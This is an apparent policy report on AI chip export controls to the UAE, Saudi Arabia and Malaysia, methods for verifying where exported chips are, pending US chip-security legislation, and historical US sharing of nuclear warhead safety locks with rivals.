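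The allocation was small compared with the companies' plans. If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 35,000 of them use 70 megawatts. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts of its Abu Dhabi cluster to start operating in 2026. That would power about 100,000 of these chips, and the full one-gigawatt cluster could run 500,000.

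On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement for some buyers in the UAE altogether. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

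Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. G42 and Core42 must apply to stay on the list after April unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. It could mean anything from moving a headquarters to selling a majority of the shares, which would give American authorities very different degrees of control.

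The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide whether to add a company to the list, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which helped review applications under the 2024 programme, have no stated role.

The rule also imposes far fewer duties than the 2024 programme did. It does not require half-yearly inventories or customer lists from G42, and it does not give American officials a specific right to enter its data centres. Morgan Lewis mentions that some Emirati companies had already developed compliance systems to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, but those requirements came with earlier authorisations. A licence condition normally applies only to the chips shipped under that licence, so the United States would need another agreement to impose the same duties on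 chips that G42 buys without a licence. The two governments may have such an agreement, but the July rule does not contain it.

BIS warned that a place on the list does not override its controls on particular uses and users. One of these controls is the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies, so G42 can import chips freely but needs permission to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers.

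In July 2026 Saudi Arabia had no equivalent list, but Morgan Lewis expected the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf partners. The November rule restored the licence requirement for a group of countries including Saudi Arabia, so Humain's purchases depend on individual approvals whose conditions are not public.

### Trade or assistance?

The table compares these arrangements with CTR.

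| | CTR | Data-centre programme, 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | UAE rule, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for security | Mainly the United States | The operator | The two companies | The approved buyers |
| Who consents | The host state, often site by site | The operator and its government | The two companies, after consulting both governments | The buyer, under an agreement between the two governments |
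| What needs guarding | Weapons and materials already in the host state | Newly imported chips | Newly imported chips and Microsoft's technology | Newly imported chips |
| Who may inspect | US officials, as far as the host allowed | US officials | Mainly Microsoft | The rule gives no specific right of entry, though BIS has an export control officer in the country |

All three chip arrangements are conditional trade. The buyers pay for the chips and the guards, American companies make a profit, and Congress doesn't have to vote for aid. The United States also provides some assistance, but it is separate from the chip sales and much smaller. For years it has worked with the UAE on the UAE's system for protecting sensitive technology, and the BIS officer there works with local authorities to monitor trade.

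The Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme guarded uranium that was already in Russia, but most of the chips in Abu Dhabi would not be there without American approval. A fair assessment of the security measures therefore compares the deal with what the buyer would have had if the United States had refused. The deal looks best if the buyer would otherwise have built a data centre with Chinese chips and no American conditions.

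The closest nuclear precedent is the sale of reactors and fuel to countries that accept inspections. These customers' need for more fuel has likewise given suppliers influence.

### Turning the bargain into a treaty

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an international version led by the United States and its democratic allies, which dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. The name refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to a system for sharing civilian nuclear technology under inspection. Members would make three commitments.

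First, member countries would regulate the most capable AI models developed or used on their territory, under safety standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find the developers of these models. Second, the countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. They could offer subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training or cash. Third, members would stop non-members from undercutting the agreement. They would coordinate their export controls on chips, and possibly extend them to cloud computing and dangerous model weights. They would also require developers to protect model weights from theft.

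An international organisation would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their own intelligence and diplomacy. A member that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to the chips and models.

O'Keefe's second commitment is the only part of these schemes that resembles Nunn-Lugar in who pays. It also creates the proposal's hardest design problem, which O'Keefe acknowledges. A country could collect its share of chips and model weights and then leave. A donor can withdraw online access to a model more easily than a data centre, and can stop cash payments more easily than either. But recipients may value a data centre most because they could keep using it if the donor changed its mind.

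Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, makes a related proposal in a 2025 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless an International AI Agency had certified that their systems for regulating AI developers met a common standard. Each country would regulate developers according to how much computing power they use, with rules that could include risk assessments, approval before large training runs, reports on how data centres are being used and checks before a model's release.

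Certification would give countries a clearer target than the current American approach does. Malaysia does not know what would end its licence requirement, and G42 has to become a US company in some undefined sense. Under Belfield's plan, a government that met the standard would qualify regardless of its other dealings with Washington. American officials would probably dislike this, since they could no longer trade chips for help with unrelated problems. The plan would also require a government to regulate AI developers throughout its territory, whereas the 2024 programme required much less of governments and put most of the duties on one company.

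Both proposals depend on the exporters staying united. If China could supply good chips in quantity to countries that the agency had not certified, losing access to American chips would be a much weaker penalty. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member. Admitting it would remove the most likely alternative supplier, but the other members would then have to trust Chinese inspections and export controls.

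Neither plan has an obvious way to deal with governments that develop AI for their own militaries. O'Keefe expects the system to work best when private companies do most of the AI development and their governments regulate them in good faith. Inspectors would find it harder to work at a defence ministry, as the Americans did at Mayak.

### After the chips arrive

The most common objection to exchanging chips for security commitments is that the buyer has less reason to comply as the chips arrive, because a supplier can refuse to ship chips but cannot easily take them back.

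Suppose an operator expects four yearly batches of chips, each worth $100 million in profit. It could make an extra $80 million by secretly renting to a banned customer, with a 50 per cent chance that inspectors catch it and the supplier cancels the remaining batches. After the first batch, the operator has $300 million of future profit at stake, so its expected loss from cheating is $150 million and it complies. After the second, the expected loss is $100 million, which still exceeds the $80 million gain. After the third, the expected loss falls to $50 million, so cheating becomes profitable.

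Better inspections would help at that point. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss after the third batch would be $90 million, and the operator would comply. But once the last batch arrives, the supplier has nothing left to withhold, however good its inspectors are, so it would need another penalty, such as a fine or a ban on dealing with American companies.

Buyers may never stop needing the supplier, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive and data centres need spare parts and software updates. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how heavily the Gulf's AI plans depend on Nvidia. A company with a fifth of its planned cluster in place would lose a lot if supplies were cut off. Short approvals such as G42's, which BIS has to renew after nine months, also keep the buyer dependent.

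This works only if the host expects to need American technology for years. Winter-Levy reports a more extreme worry among people who expect very rapid progress in AI, that a government might seize a data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, if it thought a major breakthrough was near. Losing next year's chips would matter little to the government if this year's could give it a decisive advantage. Security conditions on the operator would not help, because the government that gave the assurances would be breaking them. People who think AI will change economies and armies over decades consider this scenario much less likely, and for them the renewal argument is stronger.

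A cut-off would also hurt American companies. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and seven other American companies can now import chips there without a licence. The more these companies build there, the more an American president would hesitate to cut off the whole country. The president could still cut off a single local company, which is a reason to approve buyers one by one.

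### Countries left outside

Validated status suits companies that can afford a secure data centre, a compliance department and months of negotiations. Universities and start-ups in poor countries usually can't, and their governments may also have nobody available to negotiate assurances with the Commerce and State Departments. The Diffusion Rule partly dealt with this by exempting orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year from its quotas, which is plenty for most research but not enough for a national AI industry.

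The approach can also damage diplomatic relations. An industry source told Winter-Levy that quotas for each country would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much the United States trusted each one. Excluded governments might turn to China, and Saudi Arabia invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu while facing limits on American chips. O'Keefe proposes making membership attractive and having poorer countries help decide from the start which benefits they get. This would need money, and O'Keefe acknowledges that arms control bodies have often struggled for funding, while the American deals in the Gulf have gone to countries that bring their own money.

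### Commercial pressure on the terms

The public conditions have become looser since 2024. The data-centre programme imposed detailed duties, the November 2025 approvals imposed undisclosed ones, and the July 2026 rule lets G42 import without a licence. One explanation is that the companies selling chips and building data centres wanted faster approvals. Freifeld (2026) notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the July rule gives American technology firms opportunities to earn revenue.

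Critics also suspect political favours. In the same rule, BIS said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks. MGX's connection to the company does not prove that the decision was a favour, but it makes it harder for outsiders to believe that security was the only consideration. Published criteria would help, because anyone could then compare MGX with other applicants.

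The administration had strategic reasons too. BIS said the UAE played a key role in advancing American interests during the recent war with Iran, and the country is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. BIS expected only about 50 fewer applications a year out of the tens of thousands it handles, so reducing its workload cannot have been a major motive.

An agreement with modest conditions is sometimes better than losing the customer to China, depending on how good the Chinese offer is. Winter-Levy wrote in late 2024 that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many. A seller with so little competition can insist on inspections. Its bargaining power will shrink as Chinese production grows, which is a reason to get firm commitments now rather than settle for less.

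### Evidence that buyers comply

The Commerce Department promised in November 2025 to monitor G42 and Humain "on an ongoing basis". Neither that announcement nor the July 2026 rule includes inspection results, a count of the chips or a list of problems found. There appears to be no public audit of either company.

The available evidence comes mainly from the parties themselves. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, defended the July rule on security grounds and called some commentary about it inaccurate. Al Kaissi knows the company's safeguards well but has an obvious interest in the rule. BIS dropped G42's licence requirement eight months after the first approval, which might mean that officials were satisfied with what they had seen. But the US had military and commercial reasons to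 reward the UAE anyway, so the decision is weak evidence about G42's conduct.

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising the security requirements as part of a clearer plan for exports to the Gulf. BIS could publish the standards a company must meet but keep the layout of its alarms secret to avoid helping thieves. It could also publish how many inspections it made and whether any chips were missing. The IAEA, whose inspectors work at far more sensitive sites, states publicly each year whether it found any diversion of nuclear material. BIS must decide about G42 by April 2027 and could publish its findings then.

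## Checking where exported chips are and who uses them

Export licensing and security agreements both depend on checks after delivery. A licence condition that forbids resale has little force if officials cannot detect resales, and a buyer's promise to guard its chips is hard to trust if nobody can confirm that the chips are still there. Similarly, BIS can publish how many of G42's chips are missing only if somebody counts them.

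*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that exporters and officials had no reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. The United States therefore applied blanket controls, which required licences for many harmless buyers too. Better checks could let it approve more sales and catch more smugglers.

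### Ten checks on location, buyer and use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. BIS could carry out some itself, and exporters or independent auditors accredited by BIS could carry out others, although no accreditation scheme exists yet. The table lists the main checks with the paper's ratings.

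| Check | What it tests | Who would do it | How intrusive | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether the right chips are in the building | BIS or an auditor | Very | High |
| Remote video inspection | The same, through cameras | BIS or an auditor | Moderately, mainly during installation | Medium |
| Random return request | Whether the owner can quickly produce a particular chip | BIS or an auditor picks the chip; US officials abroad examine it | Moderately | High |
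| Delay-based location | Whether a running chip is near a known server | The chipmaker builds the system; exporters or owners run the test when BIS asks | Little | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | Who owns and controls the buyer | The exporter or an auditor | Little | Medium |
| Audit of cloud capacity | How much computing each customer received | The cloud provider reports to BIS or an auditor | Moderately | Medium |

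A check rated "high" is hard to evade, even for a well-funded, state-backed buyer. The ratings are judgements rather than trial results. Two simpler checks rate "low": tracing chips through shipping documents, which people can forge, and comparing a customer's stated use with its known line of business.

### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

On-site inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the numbers reported to BIS, so they need to know which chips should be there. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not what is in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although the 2024 data-centre programme did.

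Chips can also be moved after an inspection. CNAS describes a reported case in which 2,400 chips were kept for a time in a Malaysian data centre, where inspectors could see them, before going on to China.

Video inspections are cheaper than visits in person and easier to repeat. The IAEA keeps cameras in tamper-indicating containers at nuclear sites, and UN inspectors used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. A data centre could install similar cameras, or its staff could carry one around while an auditor directed them. The main weakness is that AI software may be able to replace the live video with a fake. Auditors can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack, but this works only while the software can't fake a convincing response in time.

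Cameras and inspectors also cover only the sites chosen for monitoring. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Counting chips at known data centres can likewise show that some are missing, but not where they have gone.

Under a system of random return requests, BIS would choose serial numbers from a central registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline would leave the owner little time to bring a chip back from another country. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

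How well this works depends on the sample size. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips on its books and has secretly sold 1,000 of them. If BIS asks for 20 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the operator has sold only 100, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and BIS would have to ask for about 230 chips to raise it to 90 per cent.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year, which would be 45 in a fleet of 10,000. Twenty requests a year would add moderately to that work, but 230 would multiply it sixfold. Catching large-scale resale would therefore take much less work than catching small thefts.

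### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location uses the fact that signals take time to travel. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

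A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector who could not rule out a radio link would use a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometres away, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be there, even on the cautious assumption. But the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Adding servers in other cities narrows the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them, but not to a specific address. Response times from two buildings 10 kilometres apart differ by only a tenth of a millisecond, and ordinary variations in network traffic can be larger than that.

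The test is harder to pass near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it was outside China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend a dense network of servers around high-risk places.

A slow reply alone does not prove that a chip is far away, because a busy network can delay a nearby chip's reply. Officials would have to treat repeated slow replies, or no reply, as a reason to investigate. Uninstalled chips cannot reply either, so the method cannot detect diversion between export and installation.

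The measurement locates the secret key, so it gives the chip's location only if nobody has extracted the key. CNAS warns that makers of commercial chips do not usually design security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand. Attackers might also take over one of the servers. The "high" rating therefore seems generous when the adversary is a government, though it is reasonable for the brokers and front companies in most known smuggling cases.

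The cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, draws on the same earlier study but puts setup and maintenance below $1 million over several years. The highest of these figures equals the price of about 310 AI chips at $40,000 each. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

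### Checking customers and what they run

A banned customer can use a chip without the chip being moved, so some checks examine who the users are rather than where the chip is. Exporters already ask buyers for basic details such as an address and financial statements. Under the enhanced checks, they would also identify the parent companies, major shareholders and directors of high-risk buyers and compare all the names with American blacklists. Commercial software can do much of this using company registers.

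These checks apply only before a sale, and their reliability depends on the registers. CNAS notes that someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose and blacklist it. Exporters also have a reason not to look too closely at large orders. Avellar and Grunewald propose having auditors confirm that exporters carried out the checks.

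For cloud rentals, an auditor can estimate how much computing a customer received from the provider's allocation logs and bills:

Total operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

When Avellar and Grunewald wrote this, US rules did not directly regulate cloud access. The rule of November 2026 has since made such audits immediately useful, but it limits the computing power a customer can use at one time rather than the total over a period. Renting 1,500 H100s for one month provides the same total as renting 500 for three months, but only the first exceeds the threshold of roughly 760 H100s. Auditors would therefore need the allocation logs, because a bill that only adds up chip-hours would show the same total in both cases.

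An audit of a single cloud provider would not reveal that a customer rents 700 chips from each of several companies. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. The Cloud Security Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, takes a modest step in this direction. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

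### Too few inspectors and too much trust

BIS could not run most of these checks on a large scale with its current staff. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. If two inspectors visited each one twice a year, and each visit took a week including travel and paperwork, the visits would occupy about ten people full-time. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would be short of resources even with that budget. They also describe its technology as outdated.

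They therefore favour methods that companies and private auditors can carry out. This saves public money but creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who depends on data centres for fees has a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor itself and repeating a sample of the audits.

Avellar and Grunewald accept that most of their checks rely to some degree on the exporter or the chips' owner supplying honest records. They argue that several imperfect checks together can still make smuggling much more costly. This is true if the checks fail for different reasons. If an inspector, a camera operator and an auditor all start from the same false inventory, their three checks may catch little more than one would.

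In a 2026 criminal case, US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. They allege that the men staged inspections of equipment that had already left. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* reports that an outside consultant has admitted taking part in the scheme. The company's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

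The case grew in December with the indictment of the Chinese national whose companies allegedly hid orders from China. Prosecutors allege that the executive worked on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). In *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*, Ehsan (2026) values the alleged diversion at $2.5 billion, more than five times the budget requested for BIS, and notes that neither Super Micro nor Nvidia faces charges.

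If the allegations are true, they count against the "high" rating for on-site inspections, at least as inspectors have carried them out so far. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people they meet and check that the machines work. A running chip that can sign a message with its own key is much better evidence than a label, so delay-based checks and inspections would strengthen each other.

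### What the other side gets from an inspection

Russia and the United States argued for years over inspections under the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) programme, but each project gave Russia something in return, such as a free alarm system or a dismantled submarine. Both governments also wanted any missing uranium back.

A data-centre operator has already paid for its chips and gains nothing more from an inspection. If inspectors find chips missing, the operator may be fined, and the discovery, like Malaysia's airport seizures, may make the country look riskier to Washington. Malaysia also has less reason of its own to guard against missing chips than Russia had to guard against uranium theft, because a missing Nvidia server poses little danger to Malaysia.

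The United States could change this by giving operators and host governments something in return for inspections. Operators with clean records could get faster licences, as the 2024 programme promised, and host governments could get access to the information. Malaysia has asked Washington who is importing AI chips into the country, and the registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose would contain much of that information. If BIS shared the serial numbers, Malaysian officials could inspect the data centres under their own law, with American training and equipment. They could visit more often than a few officers from Washington, and the arrangement would much resemble a small cooperative security programme.

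Malaysia might still prefer not to report what it found. Random returns to the US embassy would give Washington some independent evidence, and Malaysia might object to them less than to foreign inspectors walking through its data centres.

### The chip-security bills in Congress

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

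The Chip Security Act would allow methods other than a device in the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which would also count periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations and location signals as other options. The Commerce Department would choose among them and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. If it chose attestations, the law would add little to the promises buyers already make. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to the word "periodic" because operators could prepare for visits at regular intervals. The objection is sound, though the wording would not stop the department from making surprise visits.

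Chip companies have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. But Nvidia is building its own location system, which makes Foster's account easier to believe than the association's doubts.

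In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, and China objected that the package threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The other two are the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The first would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the second would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

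A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill would place new duties on businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The remote-access provision would give BIS a firmer legal basis than it has under the November rule.

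### Building limits into the chip

Some researchers want chips to enforce rules as well as report their location. CNAS describes two designs. One would limit fast connections to a fixed group of chips, so a buyer could run trained models but not assemble a cluster large enough to train a leading one. The other would slow or stop a chip when its digital licence expired, and a smuggler could not renew the licence. BIS asked for ideas on limits like these in October 2023, and chips that have them might need fewer export licences.

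Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the most powerful were the least developed. Software that measures delay could be ready soon, but secure meters and off-switches still need research. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the feature. If work began now, enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034. Limits on connections may be out of date by then, because developers are learning to train models across distant sites with ordinary internet links. Start-ups have already done so with models of up to 10 billion parameters, although leading models are far larger.

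Critics usually object that a government could use any such feature to spy on users or sabotage them. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door through which officials could read private data. Such suspicion has commercial consequences. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.

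CNAS replies that a well-designed mechanism need not monitor anyone secretly. A location check shows officials only how far away a chip could be at most, not what it is computing. Phones and data-centre chips already contain security hardware that confirms they are running approved software. CNAS's answer is a good one for location checks, provided that outsiders can examine the code.

This answer is much weaker for off-switches, because a foreign government may object to a chip that Washington can openly turn off even if it doesn't suspect a secret back door. Ansari considers this political problem harder than the engineering, because many states will refuse to give another country such leverage over them. Hospitals or banks that rely on the chips could also suffer in a dispute unrelated to smuggling, and a hidden flaw in the off-switch could let criminals use it.

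In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose ways for rivals to share control. An extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case would enforce agreed rules on the AI chip next to it. Countries could publish the design, develop it jointly, or install two processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs disagreed. With two processors, neither bloc could exploit a back door in its own without the other noticing. Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand and 1,000 devices were compromised, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of the compromised devices.

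Using two processors could also let each bloc shut down the other's chips by making its own processor return a different result. Countries would have to decide in advance what happens after a mismatch, and they would still need to trust the case around both processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's case inside the other's. This work would take years of joint engineering between governments that currently disagree about whether to allow on-site inspections.

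## Sharing safety and security technology with rivals

If rival countries ever built shared processors like those Aarne and Petrie propose, their engineers would have to work together on sensitive hardware for years. American engineers have some experience of this from work on nuclear weapons. The United States shared methods for warhead safety with the Soviet Union and later Russia, but refused similar help to China and Pakistan.

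### Coded locks on warheads

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it kept warheads at bases in allied countries, where foreign soldiers might have seized them.

The first models were simple combination locks. A four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, so a thief trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later locks had longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Engineers also placed them deep inside the warhead, where they were hard to bypass.

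American officials told the Soviet Union about PALs soon after they began using them. A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that killed millions of Americans, so the United States was safer if Moscow kept control of its weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Once Soviet engineers had the idea, they could design their own locks.

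### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain why the United States shared such methods with some countries and not others. He argues that much depends on how complex the method is. A government can pass on a basic method as a general idea. A more complex one, such as a lock built into a warhead's firing system, also requires tacit knowledge, for example of which parts fail in a fire and how to test them. Engineers have to work together to pass on this knowledge.

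Working together is risky for both sides. If Chinese engineers described a warhead in enough detail for Americans to improve its lock, the Americans might also learn how to disable it. The Americans, in turn, could reveal how their own warheads work. Engineers who meet regularly learn what the other side needs to know and how to explain it without revealing secrets. Ding therefore expects governments to share complex methods only where engineers already have close contact.

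The table sets out Ding's four cases, with a rough description of relations at the time.

| Country and period | Method | Contact between engineers | Relations with Washington | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Little | Hostile | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Limited | Wary | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Little | Poor, then close after September 2001 | Withheld |
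| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Fairly good, then worsening | Shared |

After September 2001, Washington had strong reasons to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. It needed Pakistan's support against al-Qaeda and worried that terrorists might get hold of the weapons. Lack of contact was one obstacle to helping. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American policymakers also feared risk compensation, meaning that Pakistan might keep its weapons closer to launch if they had better locks.

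### How cooperation with China began and ended

China asked for help with PALs in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site at Lop Nur and took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials turned it down, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives this account in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

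The legal objection to sharing this technology with China looks weak. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China did so in 1964. The objection would have been stronger for Pakistan, which first tested in 1998.

By 1994 Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos had concluded that Chinese warheads relied on careful handling more than on safe design. An accident that set off a warhead's conventional explosive at one point could apparently have caused a nuclear explosion. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in working on safety, and Hecker recommended including it in a programme between American and Chinese laboratories. The State Department instead limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Many officials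 in Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

The laboratories held five major workshops in the first two years. In June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for guarding and measuring nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

An investigation that began with export controls then ended the work. In 1998 a House committee led by Christopher Cox started looking into whether two American companies had helped improve Chinese rockets while using them to launch satellites. It then examined espionage at the weapons laboratories and concluded that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. A panel that reviewed the damage for the Director of Central Intelligence agreed that China had obtained secret design information by spying. The panel thought China had probably used the information to guide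 its own designs rather than copy American ones, and noted that scientific contacts could be valuable for safety. But the scandal had made those contacts politically damaging in Washington, and China also ended its participation.

Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004. A Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the George W. Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", so the weapons scientists mostly stayed away. Civilian institutes did resume work with the Americans, and together they improved security at 11 facilities near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

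### Engineering or politics?

In Hecker's account, politics was the main obstacle to cooperation on warhead safety. Scientists on both sides wanted closer contact, but officials in Washington restricted it. Hecker promoted the programme and has an interest in defending it, but the State Department's limits and the failed letter are hard to explain as engineering problems.

Ding's explanation could still be partly right. Politics may determine how much contact engineers have, which may in turn determine whether they can pass on anything complicated. In that case, a government that wanted to help a rival in an emergency would struggle, because its engineers would not know their counterparts.

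Good relations alone cannot explain the four cases, since the United States shared the idea of PALs with a hostile Soviet Union and withheld complex methods from Pakistan when the two were partners. But American leaders also had more to gain from safe Soviet and Russian warheads than from safe Chinese or Pakistani ones, and this political explanation fits the cases as well as Ding's does. Both times the United States shared its methods, it shared them with Moscow, which had by far the largest arsenal that could be used against Americans.

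With only four cases, it is easy to find explanations that fit. An explanation that predicted "shared" or "withheld" at random would be right about all four one time in 16 (0.5⁴), and someone who tried ten such explanations would have a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one that fitted. Ding's interviews and archival documents are better evidence than the pattern across the cases, because they can show why officials made a particular decision. Even so, four cases are too few to separate the effect of contact from that of politics.

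The Chinese case also shows a drawback of close contact. Hecker thinks Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and organised research more than they wanted particular weapons data. China later rebuilt its weapons academy on similar lines. It did most of this after the Americans had cut ties, so ending the programme did not stop the rebuilding. Still, engineers who work together long enough to share tacit knowledge about safety will probably also share some about other work.

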